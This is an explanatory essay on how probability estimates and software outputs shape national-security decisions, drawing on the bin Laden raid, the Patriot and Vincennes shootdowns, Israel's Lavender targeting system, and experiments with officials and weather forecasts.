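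Leon Panetta, the CIA director, often ended meetings by going round the table and asking how sure each person was that bin Laden was in the compound. The best-known estimates range from John's 95% to the 30 or 40% given by the teams assigned to argue the sceptical side, but accounts differ. Kompas puts John's confidence at no more than 80%. Mark Bowden, a journalist who interviewed Obama about the raid, gave the lowest estimate as 20% in BTPM NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012). Advisers may have changed their figures between meetings, or remembered them differently once they knew that bin Laden had been there.

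Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad at 60%. The advisers had all seen the same intelligence, so he thought they disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he said the evidence for those weapons had been stronger than the evidence about Abbottabad.

Pollack was surprised to learn that CIA analysts had used percentages, but Kay and King write that after the Iraq failures the government expected analysts to quantify their confidence this way. The DIA issued a note against percentages four years after the raid, which suggests that the agencies had no common practice.

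Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". He told his advisers that it was "a flip of the coin" and that he could not base the decision on any greater certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that he put the odds at about 50%. Kay and King think he meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama's explanation on television a few days after the raid fits Kay and King's reading. He called it "a 55/45 situation" and immediately added that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was in the compound. But Bowden, who interviewed Obama, understood that he had decided early on that the odds were roughly even, and would act on that basis if he acted at all.

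The figures given before the bin Laden raid did not always refer to the same thing. *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020) reports that Obama's memoir describes the final review as a "50-50 call" and says that Hillary Clinton called it 51–49 while going through the dangers of a raid. Clinton was apparently describing how close the decision was, not the chance that bin Laden was in the house.

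The choice also depended on how each option could go wrong. Bombing the compound would have left rubble and the remains of about 20 people, and Corn recounts in *How Obama Got Bin Laden* that aides feared they would find no proof there of bin Laden's death. A small missile might miss. A raid could settle who lived there, but it risked American lives and a fight with Pakistani forces. Bowden calls the raid by far the riskiest choice for the president.

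Obama said his main concern about the bin Laden raid was whether the team could get in and out safely. If Pakistani forces surrounded the compound, McRaven was inclined to have the men hold their position while diplomats negotiated, but Obama would not leave their fate to Pakistan's government. He and his advisers also insisted on backup. One helicopter crash-landed during the raid, and the team switched to a reserve plan. Planning for such failures resembles the search for weak points in robust decision making, and it would still have been necessary if Obama had known the exact probability that bin Laden was present.

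### How the estimates could have been combined

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers could have spared him much of the confusion. Suppose he had heard only two estimates, 40% and 80%, and found them equally credible. He would have been like someone drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, without knowing which urn was which. The chance of drawing red is the average, 60%. If he had found the higher estimate twice as credible, he should have counted it twice, which gives (80 + 80 + 40) / 3, or about 67%.

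The same method can be applied to the figures reported from the debate. The simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is about 69%, well above 50%. Obama's advisers could then have adjusted this average for the credibility of each source. The sceptical team deserved less weight because its job was to argue against the evidence, and John may have been too involved in the hunt to judge it neutrally. If Obama did mean 50%, he gave the lowest estimates too much influence.

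Leaders who fear failure may lower their estimate of the chance of success, but Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that they should express that caution in the value they place on outcomes. In the hostage example, a prime minister who lowers 70% to 60% because a failed assault would be terrible counts the danger twice. Her value of −200 for failure has already raised the chance of success she requires to 67%, so the lower estimate would lead her to call off a rescue that her own values support.

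Averaging works only if the analysts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst would raise their estimate after hearing what the other knows. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives about 84%. Averaging is easier to defend for Abbottabad because, according to Morell, everyone had seen the same intelligence.

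A combined figure would not have been enough for Obama to decide whether to wait. To help with such decisions, Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move as new information arrives. Suppose the hostage rescue has a 70% chance of success, so that acting tonight is worth +10, and a day's delay does no harm. If tomorrow's estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80%, waiting is worth about 17, because the prime minister can call off the rescue at 60%. Suppose instead there is a 35% chance of learning that the rescue is certain to succeed, a 15% chance of learning that it is certain to fail, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting is then worth 40. Tonight's estimate is 70% in both cases, but she has a much stronger reason to wait in the second. John's warning that the information was unlikely to improve may therefore have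 been as useful to Obama as his percentage.

Obama approved the raid while describing the odds as roughly even, so an estimate of 69% would probably have led him to the same choice. Averaging his advisers' estimates could not have supplied the evidence they lacked. In his interview with WUSF, Friedman suggested telling the president that the chance was 65%, that personal estimates ranged from 40 to 95%, and that the intelligence was probably as good as it would get. The article had advised against giving a range, but here the range would be useful because it could prompt the president to question the estimates. When the interviewer objected that a president would immediately ask who had given the low figure, Friedman replied that the president should ask that question.

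## Two opposed views of figures produced by machines: too much trust or too little

Before the Abbottabad raid, Obama could ask the adviser who gave the lowest figure to defend it. An officer who receives a figure from software usually has nobody to question, and must decide how far to rely on it in the time available. Some researchers expect people in a hurry to let the machine's output replace their own judgement. Others expect them to reject good advice because it came from a machine, especially when lives are at stake. Commentators have tied both views to the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988.

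### How a machine's output replaces judgement

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied airline pilots, explain automation bias as a mental shortcut. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), this explanation draws on the idea that people spend as little mental effort as they can. On this view, a pilot who suspects an engine fire may act on the computer's warning because that takes less effort than comparing several instruments, even if she doesn't think the computer is more reliable than she is.

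Checking also seems less worthwhile the better a system performs. Suppose software in the hostage crisis identifies the building where the captors are, and is wrong once in 50 times. An officer who takes ten minutes to check each answer will need more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. After weeks without finding any, the officer may well stop checking. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described a mild example in a 2016 email after testing the company's driver-assistance system. He admitted in the email, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their report on automation bias, that he had grown so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

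Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. If the software is wrong once in 50 times and a check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile when acting on an error would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay it causes. Sending a rescue team to the wrong house would normally do far more than 50 times as much harm as the delay, but perhaps not if the captors have begun to kill.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who study how people work with automation, put more weight on trust. They attribute automation bias to a belief that the system works better than it does. The system's reputation can create that belief before anyone has used it, and an organisation can reinforce the belief by discouraging people from challenging the system. They also found that the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it gives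 no indication of confidence in each case. A program that proposes a strike is therefore more likely to cause this bias than one that displays the same information on a map.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so a commander who habitually defers to software will become less able to notice its mistakes. An Air France crash into the Atlantic in 2009 offers some support. Ice on the airliner led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report concern after the crash that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also blame a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand.

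### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people rely on the system's output, or lack of output, without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they look at that evidence and follow the system anyway. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies military and civilian automation, defines automation bias to include both failures.

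Suppose the software marks the north building, but a scout has reported that it is empty, and the report is on the officer's desk. An officer who never opens the report shows weak bias. One who reads it and still sends the team north, only because the software marked that building, shows strong bias. A rule that somebody must read every scout's report might prevent the first mistake, but not the second. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish the two morally, regarding weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as a surrender of the judgement that the officer has a duty to exercise.

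Both forms of bias require contrary evidence that the officer could realistically have used. If no scout had visited the building, following the software would be an error but not a sign of bias. The same applies if a scout's report existed but the officer had forty buildings to assess and no time to open it.

Following a machine against one's own judgement may often be rational. Suppose hostages are in either the north or the south building. The software picks the right one 90% of the time, the officer 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the software is right and the officer wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The software is therefore right in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of their disagreements, so the officer should usually defer to it.

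Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a person may know why the system is unreliable in a particular case. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a credit score even though he knows the system was trained on too few applicants with irregular incomes, like the one in front of him. In the hostage case, the officer might know that the software is using old footage and is right only 60% of the time when it does. When the two disagree, the software would then be right only about 39% of the time (0.18/0.46), so the officer should overrule it.

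They also argue that a user's confidence in his own assessment has no bearing on whether his trust in the system is misplaced. This is true of how sure the officer feels, but how often he is right matters a good deal, as the calculation shows. So nobody can diagnose strong bias just from seeing a person defer to a machine.

### Why people reject a machine's advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgement. They called this "algorithm aversion". If software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a human adviser in 20, an officer who switches to the adviser after the software's first visible error will make 10 more mistakes in every 100 decisions.

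People may forgive a human adviser's mistake more readily than a program's because the adviser can explain it and promise to do better, while the program's mistake looks like a defect that will recur. Consistent with this, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted an automated aid more once they were told why it might err. That trust was not necessarily deserved, since the aid had made twice as many errors as the participants.

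Commanders also have reason to be cautious because they are responsible for the outcome. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that under US policy people remain responsible even when a system acts autonomously, and expects militaries to hold commanders and operators to account for accidents. A commander who will have to answer for a strike may be more willing to rely on an intelligence officer who can defend the recommendation than on a score that nobody can explain.

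The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky thinks people are most reluctant to trust machines when the risks are high, as in choosing targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), he complains that lawyers and ethicists keep saying, without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. He and two colleagues found the opposite tendency in an experiment, though he warns against relying on a single study.

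But responsibility can also make people defer to a machine, even one they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could predict reoffending reliably but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, may attract suspicion as "overprescribers". Whether accountable people avoid a system or defer to it probably depends on whether their organisation punishes them more severely for following it when it is wrong or for overruling it when it is right.

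Too little trust in a machine can also cause deaths. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn uses this example to argue that human control is not always safer. The harm from too little trust may also attract less attention than the harm from too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A commander who ignores a correct warning may therefore face less criticism than one who fires because of a false warning.

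### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them without a human command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

The Patriot incidents are the strongest of the three cases for the over-trust view. In some of them, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The operators had learned to trust the system, which had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that training relied on "rote drills" instead of developing judgement. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic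 system with poorly trained staff is, in effect, fully automatic.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators followed the system's classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This may not show strong bias, because noticing a faulty display was not evidence that a particular aircraft was friendly. The operators may have had a reason to distrust the system in general but no usable evidence against the classification in front of them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the shootings in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's displays, software and protocols as well as the philosophy behind its use.

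The base rate also makes a system like this easy to over-trust. Suppose 10,000 allied flights and 10 enemy missiles cross the area that a battery defends. The system detects every missile and mistakes only one flight in 1,000 for an enemy, so it produces 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones. An operator who has heard that it classifies 99.9% of flights correctly, and so fires at every alarm, will be firing at an allied aircraft half the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate system can still be dangerous to obey when most of what it tracks is friendly.

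### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system, a network of radar, computers and displays, was among the most advanced in the navy.

After the Iran Air disaster, suspicion first fell on the Aegis system. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the ship's main radar had broken down in June, and that Captain Will Rogers had said he mistook the aircraft for an Iranian fighter because of information from the system. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that by August, leaks from the official inquiry had shifted the blame to the sailors.

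The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that algorithm aversion led the crew to reject a correct identification by Aegis. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked. That remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting only a Mode III transponder code, as an airliner would. But military aircraft can also transmit Mode III, and Crowe noted that the sensors had given no clear sign that this was not a fighter. The crew had data that pointed towards an airliner, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as one.

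The first error began with a machine's reading. An operator selected the aircraft's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, and queried its transponder. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area near the airfield. It picked up a Mode II signal, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by atmospheric conditions.

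The crew relied too heavily on one brief signal that never returned, but they did look for other evidence. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor found no match, partly because the room was dark, the timetable crossed time zones and the flight was late. The officer also knew that Iranian military aircraft could transmit both codes, so the civilian one did not rule out a fighter.

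The second error had more to do with trust in colleagues. In the last minute or so, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence repeated this to Rogers without glancing at his own display. He later told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

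Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously made the data fit an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". This differs from algorithm aversion, since nobody had compared the computer's evidence with a colleague's and judged the machine less trustworthy. Still, the adviser's remark shows how confidence in people can lead decision-makers to disregard what is on a screen, with the same harm.

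Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Among Fogarty's superiors, Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent had determined Rogers's decision, whereas General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. American officers were investigating their own forces, and they cleared the crew of culpable conduct while assigning much of the blame to Iran. But the evidence that the aircraft was climbing came from the ship's recordings and contradicted the crew's account, so there is little reason to think it was biased in the navy's favor.

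### Lavender's scores and the officers who approved them

Lavender, one of the systems Israel used in Gaza, scored each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group as a percentage. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the score, as did frequently changing phone numbers or addresses. The legal blog Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) summarises allegations by +972 Magazine and The Guardian that Lavender and a related system, the Gospel, generated targets at an unprecedented rate for an overly permissive bombing campaign. Other accounts said that officers sometimes spent only seconds approving a target.

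Kahn and colleagues point to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, and they also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, which supports them only in part. Sources told the Post that checking a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. But they also said the army had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

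Checking each target's sex would remove few errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people on a list are not militants, that ten of those 100 are women, and that all the militants are men. The check would remove the ten women and leave 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

The Israel Defense Forces told the Post that their tools had made human-led targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official said an officer had to approve every recommendation. However, an officer's approval does not show that anyone examined the evidence.

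The claim that officers knowingly accepted errors also appears in the reporting that Kahn and colleagues dispute. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, the +972 investigation found that officers accepted in advance that Lavender was right only 90% of the time. One intelligence officer defended this by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". Experts likewise told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions, not from machines beyond human control.

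Rubber-stamping and accepted error rates are therefore compatible explanations. Commanders who accept one mistake in ten give their staff little reason to examine each name. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators had no reasonable chance to check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. This seems right about the operators, but the commanders may still have trusted the accuracy figure too much. If half the people on a list have a 97% chance of being militants and the other half an 83% chance, the list is 90% accurate overall. An officer who approves a name from the weaker half accepts a 17% chance of error rather than the list's average of 10%.

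Senior commanders could not always judge how far to trust the software, because their reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. If they did not know that a machine was involved, they could not defer to its advice or reject it on the grounds that it came from a machine.

Even officers who trusted the software exactly as much as it deserved could cause far more destruction with it. The army's former chief of staff said that analysts had produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel was introduced, and that the system then generated 100 a day. Shereshevsky worries that this might weaken restraint. The law allows armies to attack lawful targets but does not require it, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target.

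## Does a number change what the decision maker chooses?

A number changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the decision threshold from the probability the decision maker would have assumed without it. In the hostage example, the threshold is 67%. A prime minister who takes "likely" to mean 75% sends the team if she is told "likely", but not if she is told "65%". If she takes "likely" to mean 60%, she refuses in both cases.

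### The 2017 experiments on national security officials

Friedman and colleagues tested this in two preregistered survey experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 407 officials were students at the National War College and Air University. About 62% were active-duty American officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel, colonel or the naval equivalent. Another 13% were foreign officers, and the rest were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. A further 3,017 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

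In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read probabilities in words from an official seven-term scale, and others read them as percentages. Each proposal had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

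In the neutral version of the rescue, ISIS holds three American aid workers. Analysts think there is a 65% chance ("likely") that they are in a compound in Manbij, Syria. If they are, special forces have an 80% chance ("very likely") of bringing them out alive. There is a 50% chance that American soldiers will be killed or wounded, and a 35% chance ("unlikely") that civilians will be. If the raid fails, ISIS will almost certainly execute the hostages.

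The results did not support any of the critics' three predictions: that numbers would increase support for risky action, strengthen the effect of whatever the estimate suggested, or make readers less willing to wait. The table shows how average support for action changed when percentages replaced words. An asterisk marks a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

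| Readers and proposal | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War College officials, hostage rescue | −0.44 | −0.92* | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| War College officials, drone strike | +0.13 | −0.55 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| War College officials, aid to local forces | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| War College officials, all proposals | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Online participants, all proposals | −0.39* | −0.75* | −0.16 | −0.45* |

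Numbers clearly made the online participants more cautious. The evidence about officials is narrower, because the War College group's support dropped clearly only for the neutral hostage rescue. Across all proposals, the group's support fell by a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance, and in four of the nine combinations it rose slightly.

That drop was probably not due to chance, because it recurred among the 199 officials at Air University, who read only the neutral rescue. Their average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so officials who read percentages still slightly favoured the rescue on average, but they also slightly favoured waiting.

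### Why numbers made readers more cautious

Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people who read percentages weighed the risks more carefully or were reluctant to base a decision on figures. These people reported slightly more confidence in their choices, though not significantly so, which makes it unlikely that the numbers merely confused them.

Another explanation is that the percentages made the raid look worse than the words did. The researchers replaced each word with a percentage near the middle of its band on the official scale, so "unlikely" became 35%. But people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%, according to an earlier review by Mosteller and Youtz that Friedman and colleagues used to check their second experiment. Officials who read the words this way would have put the chance of rescuing the hostages at about 59% (0.69 × 0.85)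 and the risk to civilians at 16%. For those who read percentages, the figures were 52% (0.65 × 0.80) and 35%.

If this is right, the percentages corrected a misreading and did not change how officials think about risk. That would still be a good reason to use them, since officials who read the verbal estimates may have supported a raid they thought was safer than the analysts meant to convey.

Percentages also let a reader combine estimates. If a rescue depends on two independent conditions with probabilities of 65% and 80%, it has a 52% chance of success. A reader told only that the conditions are "likely" and "very likely" can't do this calculation, and may overestimate the chance of success.

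Both versions of the rescue proposal also warned readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so the test did not cover the case that worries critics most, a number given without such a warning. The analysts in the proposals were human, so the results may not apply to a percentage from software.

A survey also leaves out most of what makes a crisis hard. The officials answered with nobody waiting and no lives at stake, and they could not question the analyst or hear a colleague disagree. In a crisis, a president may be thinking about allies, the law or the last raid that failed, and any of these could matter more than a change from "likely" to 65%. The experiment measured only support for the action, and there is no correct level of support for the Manbij raid, so the results cannot show whether the more cautious officials chose better.

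### When people have to produce the number themselves

In the second experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,561 online participants made their own estimates on 35 questions. Thirty had factual answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The other five were forecasts, such as whether the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some participants had to answer in percentages and others with the seven official terms.

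Friedman and colleagues converted the verbal estimates into percentages and rounded the numerical ones just as coarsely, so that they could compare the two groups fairly. They scored each estimate by its squared error. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than officials who used words, and online participants who used percentages scored 11% worse than those who used words.

The main reason was overconfidence. The officials' numerical estimates were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the verbal ones, roughly the difference between saying 76% and saying 69%. Under this scoring method, saying 76% instead of 69% improves the score by about 0.04 when the claim is true and worsens it by about 0.10 when it is false, so it improves the average score only for someone who is right more than about 72% of the time.

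The size of the penalty depends on how the words are converted to numbers. It fell to 6% for officials when the researchers used the typical readings from Mosteller and Youtz. The experiment's official scale defined "remote" as anything up to 14%, but many people may save that word for much smaller chances. The researchers note that some verbal answers may therefore have looked modest only because people avoided the extreme terms.

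They also found that the harm came mostly from the weakest estimators. Without the worst-scoring quarter, the gap among officials shrank to 5%, and among the better-scoring half it was not significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing people for their bad scores will shrink almost any gap in scores. Training may help, though. The researchers cite a forecasting project in which an hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence.

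Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993), in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, found that asking people to judge probabilities could bias their next choices. To explore this, Erev and Wallsten (1993), in *The Effect of Explicit Probabilities on Decision Weights*, had people choose among gambles that depended on events in a video game. One group could judge the odds from the screen and chose without being asked for an estimate. A second group estimated the probabilities before choosing, and a third saw the true probabilities in place of the events.

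Explicit probabilities, whether true or estimated, made people less sensitive to how much they could win or lose. People avoided risk more when the gambles offered gains and sought it more when the gambles involved losses. Those who had made their own estimates also made choices that lowered their expected profit.

The gambles were part of a game with no lives at stake, but the loss of sensitivity to outcomes would matter in a crisis. In the hostage example, a 60% chance of success is too low if waiting does no harm, but high enough if the captors have started killing hostages. A prime minister who fixes on the 60% may treat both situations the same way. The harm to profit, however, came from people's own estimates, which fits the second of the 2017 experiments. It seems safer to give a leader a carefully prepared figure than to ask her for one just before she decides.

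### Weather forecasts and the road-salting experiment

The effect of numbers on decision quality is easier to measure when the right choice is known. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her students studied such decisions using weather forecasts. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues (2007) asked participants whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. For half the forecasts, participants also had a colour-coded chart of the probability of such winds. With the chart, they issued fewer advisories when strong winds were unlikely and more when strong winds were very likely. So seeing a probability can make people either more or less likely to act, depending on how high it is.

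*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, describes a larger experiment with 304 students. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they either spent $1,000 on salt or spent nothing and paid a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. The money was virtual, but students who managed it well received a small cash prize.

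All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the probability of freezing as a percentage, such as "20% chance", and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth group received advice from a decision-support system, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17% but did not display that chance.

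| Forecast | Average expected loss per night compared with the best choice | Salted when not worthwhile | Failed to salt when worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and probability | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Both numerical groups chose significantly better than the students who saw only the temperature, even though the numbers added little information. The forecast temperature and the probability of freezing were so closely related that a student could have ranked most nights by risk of freezing from the temperature alone. The probability mainly made it easier to see when the risk justified the cost.

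But the students with percentages were the group that most often failed to salt. They could still lose less money overall if most of the nights they skipped were only slightly too risky to leave unsalted. When the chance of freezing is 20%, the expected penalty for not salting is $1,200, which is $200 more than the salt costs. At 50%, the expected penalty is $3,000, or $2,000 more than the salt.

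In the 2017 experiments, percentages reduced support for a risky raid, but here they reduced spending on protection. Erev and Wallsten found that explicit probabilities made people more willing to gamble when they faced losses, which may explain part of the difference. Buying salt and paying a penalty are both losses, while the hostage rescue has more to do with saving lives, where people tend to avoid gambles. This is only part of the explanation because a rescue can also kill hostages and soldiers.

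The advice was less useful than the probabilities. A student who always followed it would have made the best choice every night, but the group that received it did not do significantly better than the group that saw only temperatures. Software that recommends an action to a commander without showing the underlying probability may lose much of the benefit of calculating it.

Some caution is needed in applying this to a crisis. The main comparison covered only about 150 students. The order in which students saw the more and less accurate forecasts affected the results, so LeClerc compared only students who saw the more accurate ones first. The probabilities were reliable by design, and students learned the outcome after every night. A prime minister may face only one hostage crisis in her career, with an estimate whose reliability nobody has checked. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related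 Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the same experiments, so it is not separate evidence. But LeClerc also cites Roulston and colleagues, who devised the salting task and found in 2006 that people made better decisions when given uncertainty estimates.

### Success, failure and the first number heard

A 70% chance of success is also a 30% chance of failure, and people may choose differently depending on which figure they hear. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they read that 90% of patients survived the first month after surgery, 84% of the doctors chose it, but only 50% did when they read that 10% died in that month. The doctors had the training to see that the two figures meant the same thing, but the wording still apparently changed the choice of about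 a third of them.

Wording can also make a gamble more or less attractive than a certain result. LeClerc describes Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. Only 22% chose it when it was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die.

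The hostage rescue can be described in the same two ways. Suppose negotiation is certain to free two of six hostages and the captors will kill the rest, while an assault has a one-third chance of freeing all six. Negotiation sounds better if an adviser says it "will save two" than if the adviser says it "will leave four dead", although both statements give the prime minister accurate numbers. Professional experience may not prevent this effect. In 2014, Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave 30 problems of this kind to American intelligence agents and college students, and found that the agents were more affected by the wording than the students and more confident in their choices.

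People also tend to stay close to the first number they hear, even when it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack demonstrated it in 2006 with German legal professionals, who threw a pair of dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a total of either 3 or 9. Although the participants all knew that the throw had no bearing on the case, those who threw a 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 proposed about eight.

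An estimate from a colleague or a computer is relevant, so people should take some account of it, but they may give it too much weight and then present the result as their own view. When Leon Panetta polled officials one by one about bin Laden, the first answer could have influenced the later ones. An analyst who sees a system's estimate of 80% before forming an opinion could likewise be influenced by it and report 75%. A prime minister who treats these as two independent estimates would be counting the system's estimate twice.

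### Skill with numbers

Readers also differ in numeracy, their ability to understand and use numbers. In a 2006 experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other had 1 out of 10. The second bowl offered better odds, but 33% of the less numerate participants and 5% of the more numerate chose the first, apparently because it had more coloured beans.

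In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, another dissertation from Joslyn's group, Grounds (2016) asked whether all users could benefit equally from probabilistic forecasts. In the article Grounds and Joslyn later published, everyone except people with extremely low numeracy made better road-salting decisions with probabilities, and no group made worse ones. This suggests that poor numeracy is not a good reason to keep percentages from a minister. However, people who understand percentages can still be too ready to give them. In the second of their 2017 experiments, Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numeracy explained why people who answered in percentages did worse than those who used words.

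### Israel in 1975: a ten-point rise in the risk of war

Early in 1975, Israel and Egypt were negotiating through the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger. The CIA warned that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own analysis. Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre at the ministry, prepared it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes the project.

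They compared the display they wanted for leaders to an aircraft cockpit, with one dial for the probability of each event a leader might worry about. Their final list had 22 such events, including war with Syria, an oil boycott and a change of regime in Egypt. Interviewers questioned 19 analysts, academics and ministry staff, typically for about three hours each. These experts estimated how likely each event would be if the talks succeeded and if they failed. For some events, they also considered who might get the blame. The resulting report was under 2,000 words.

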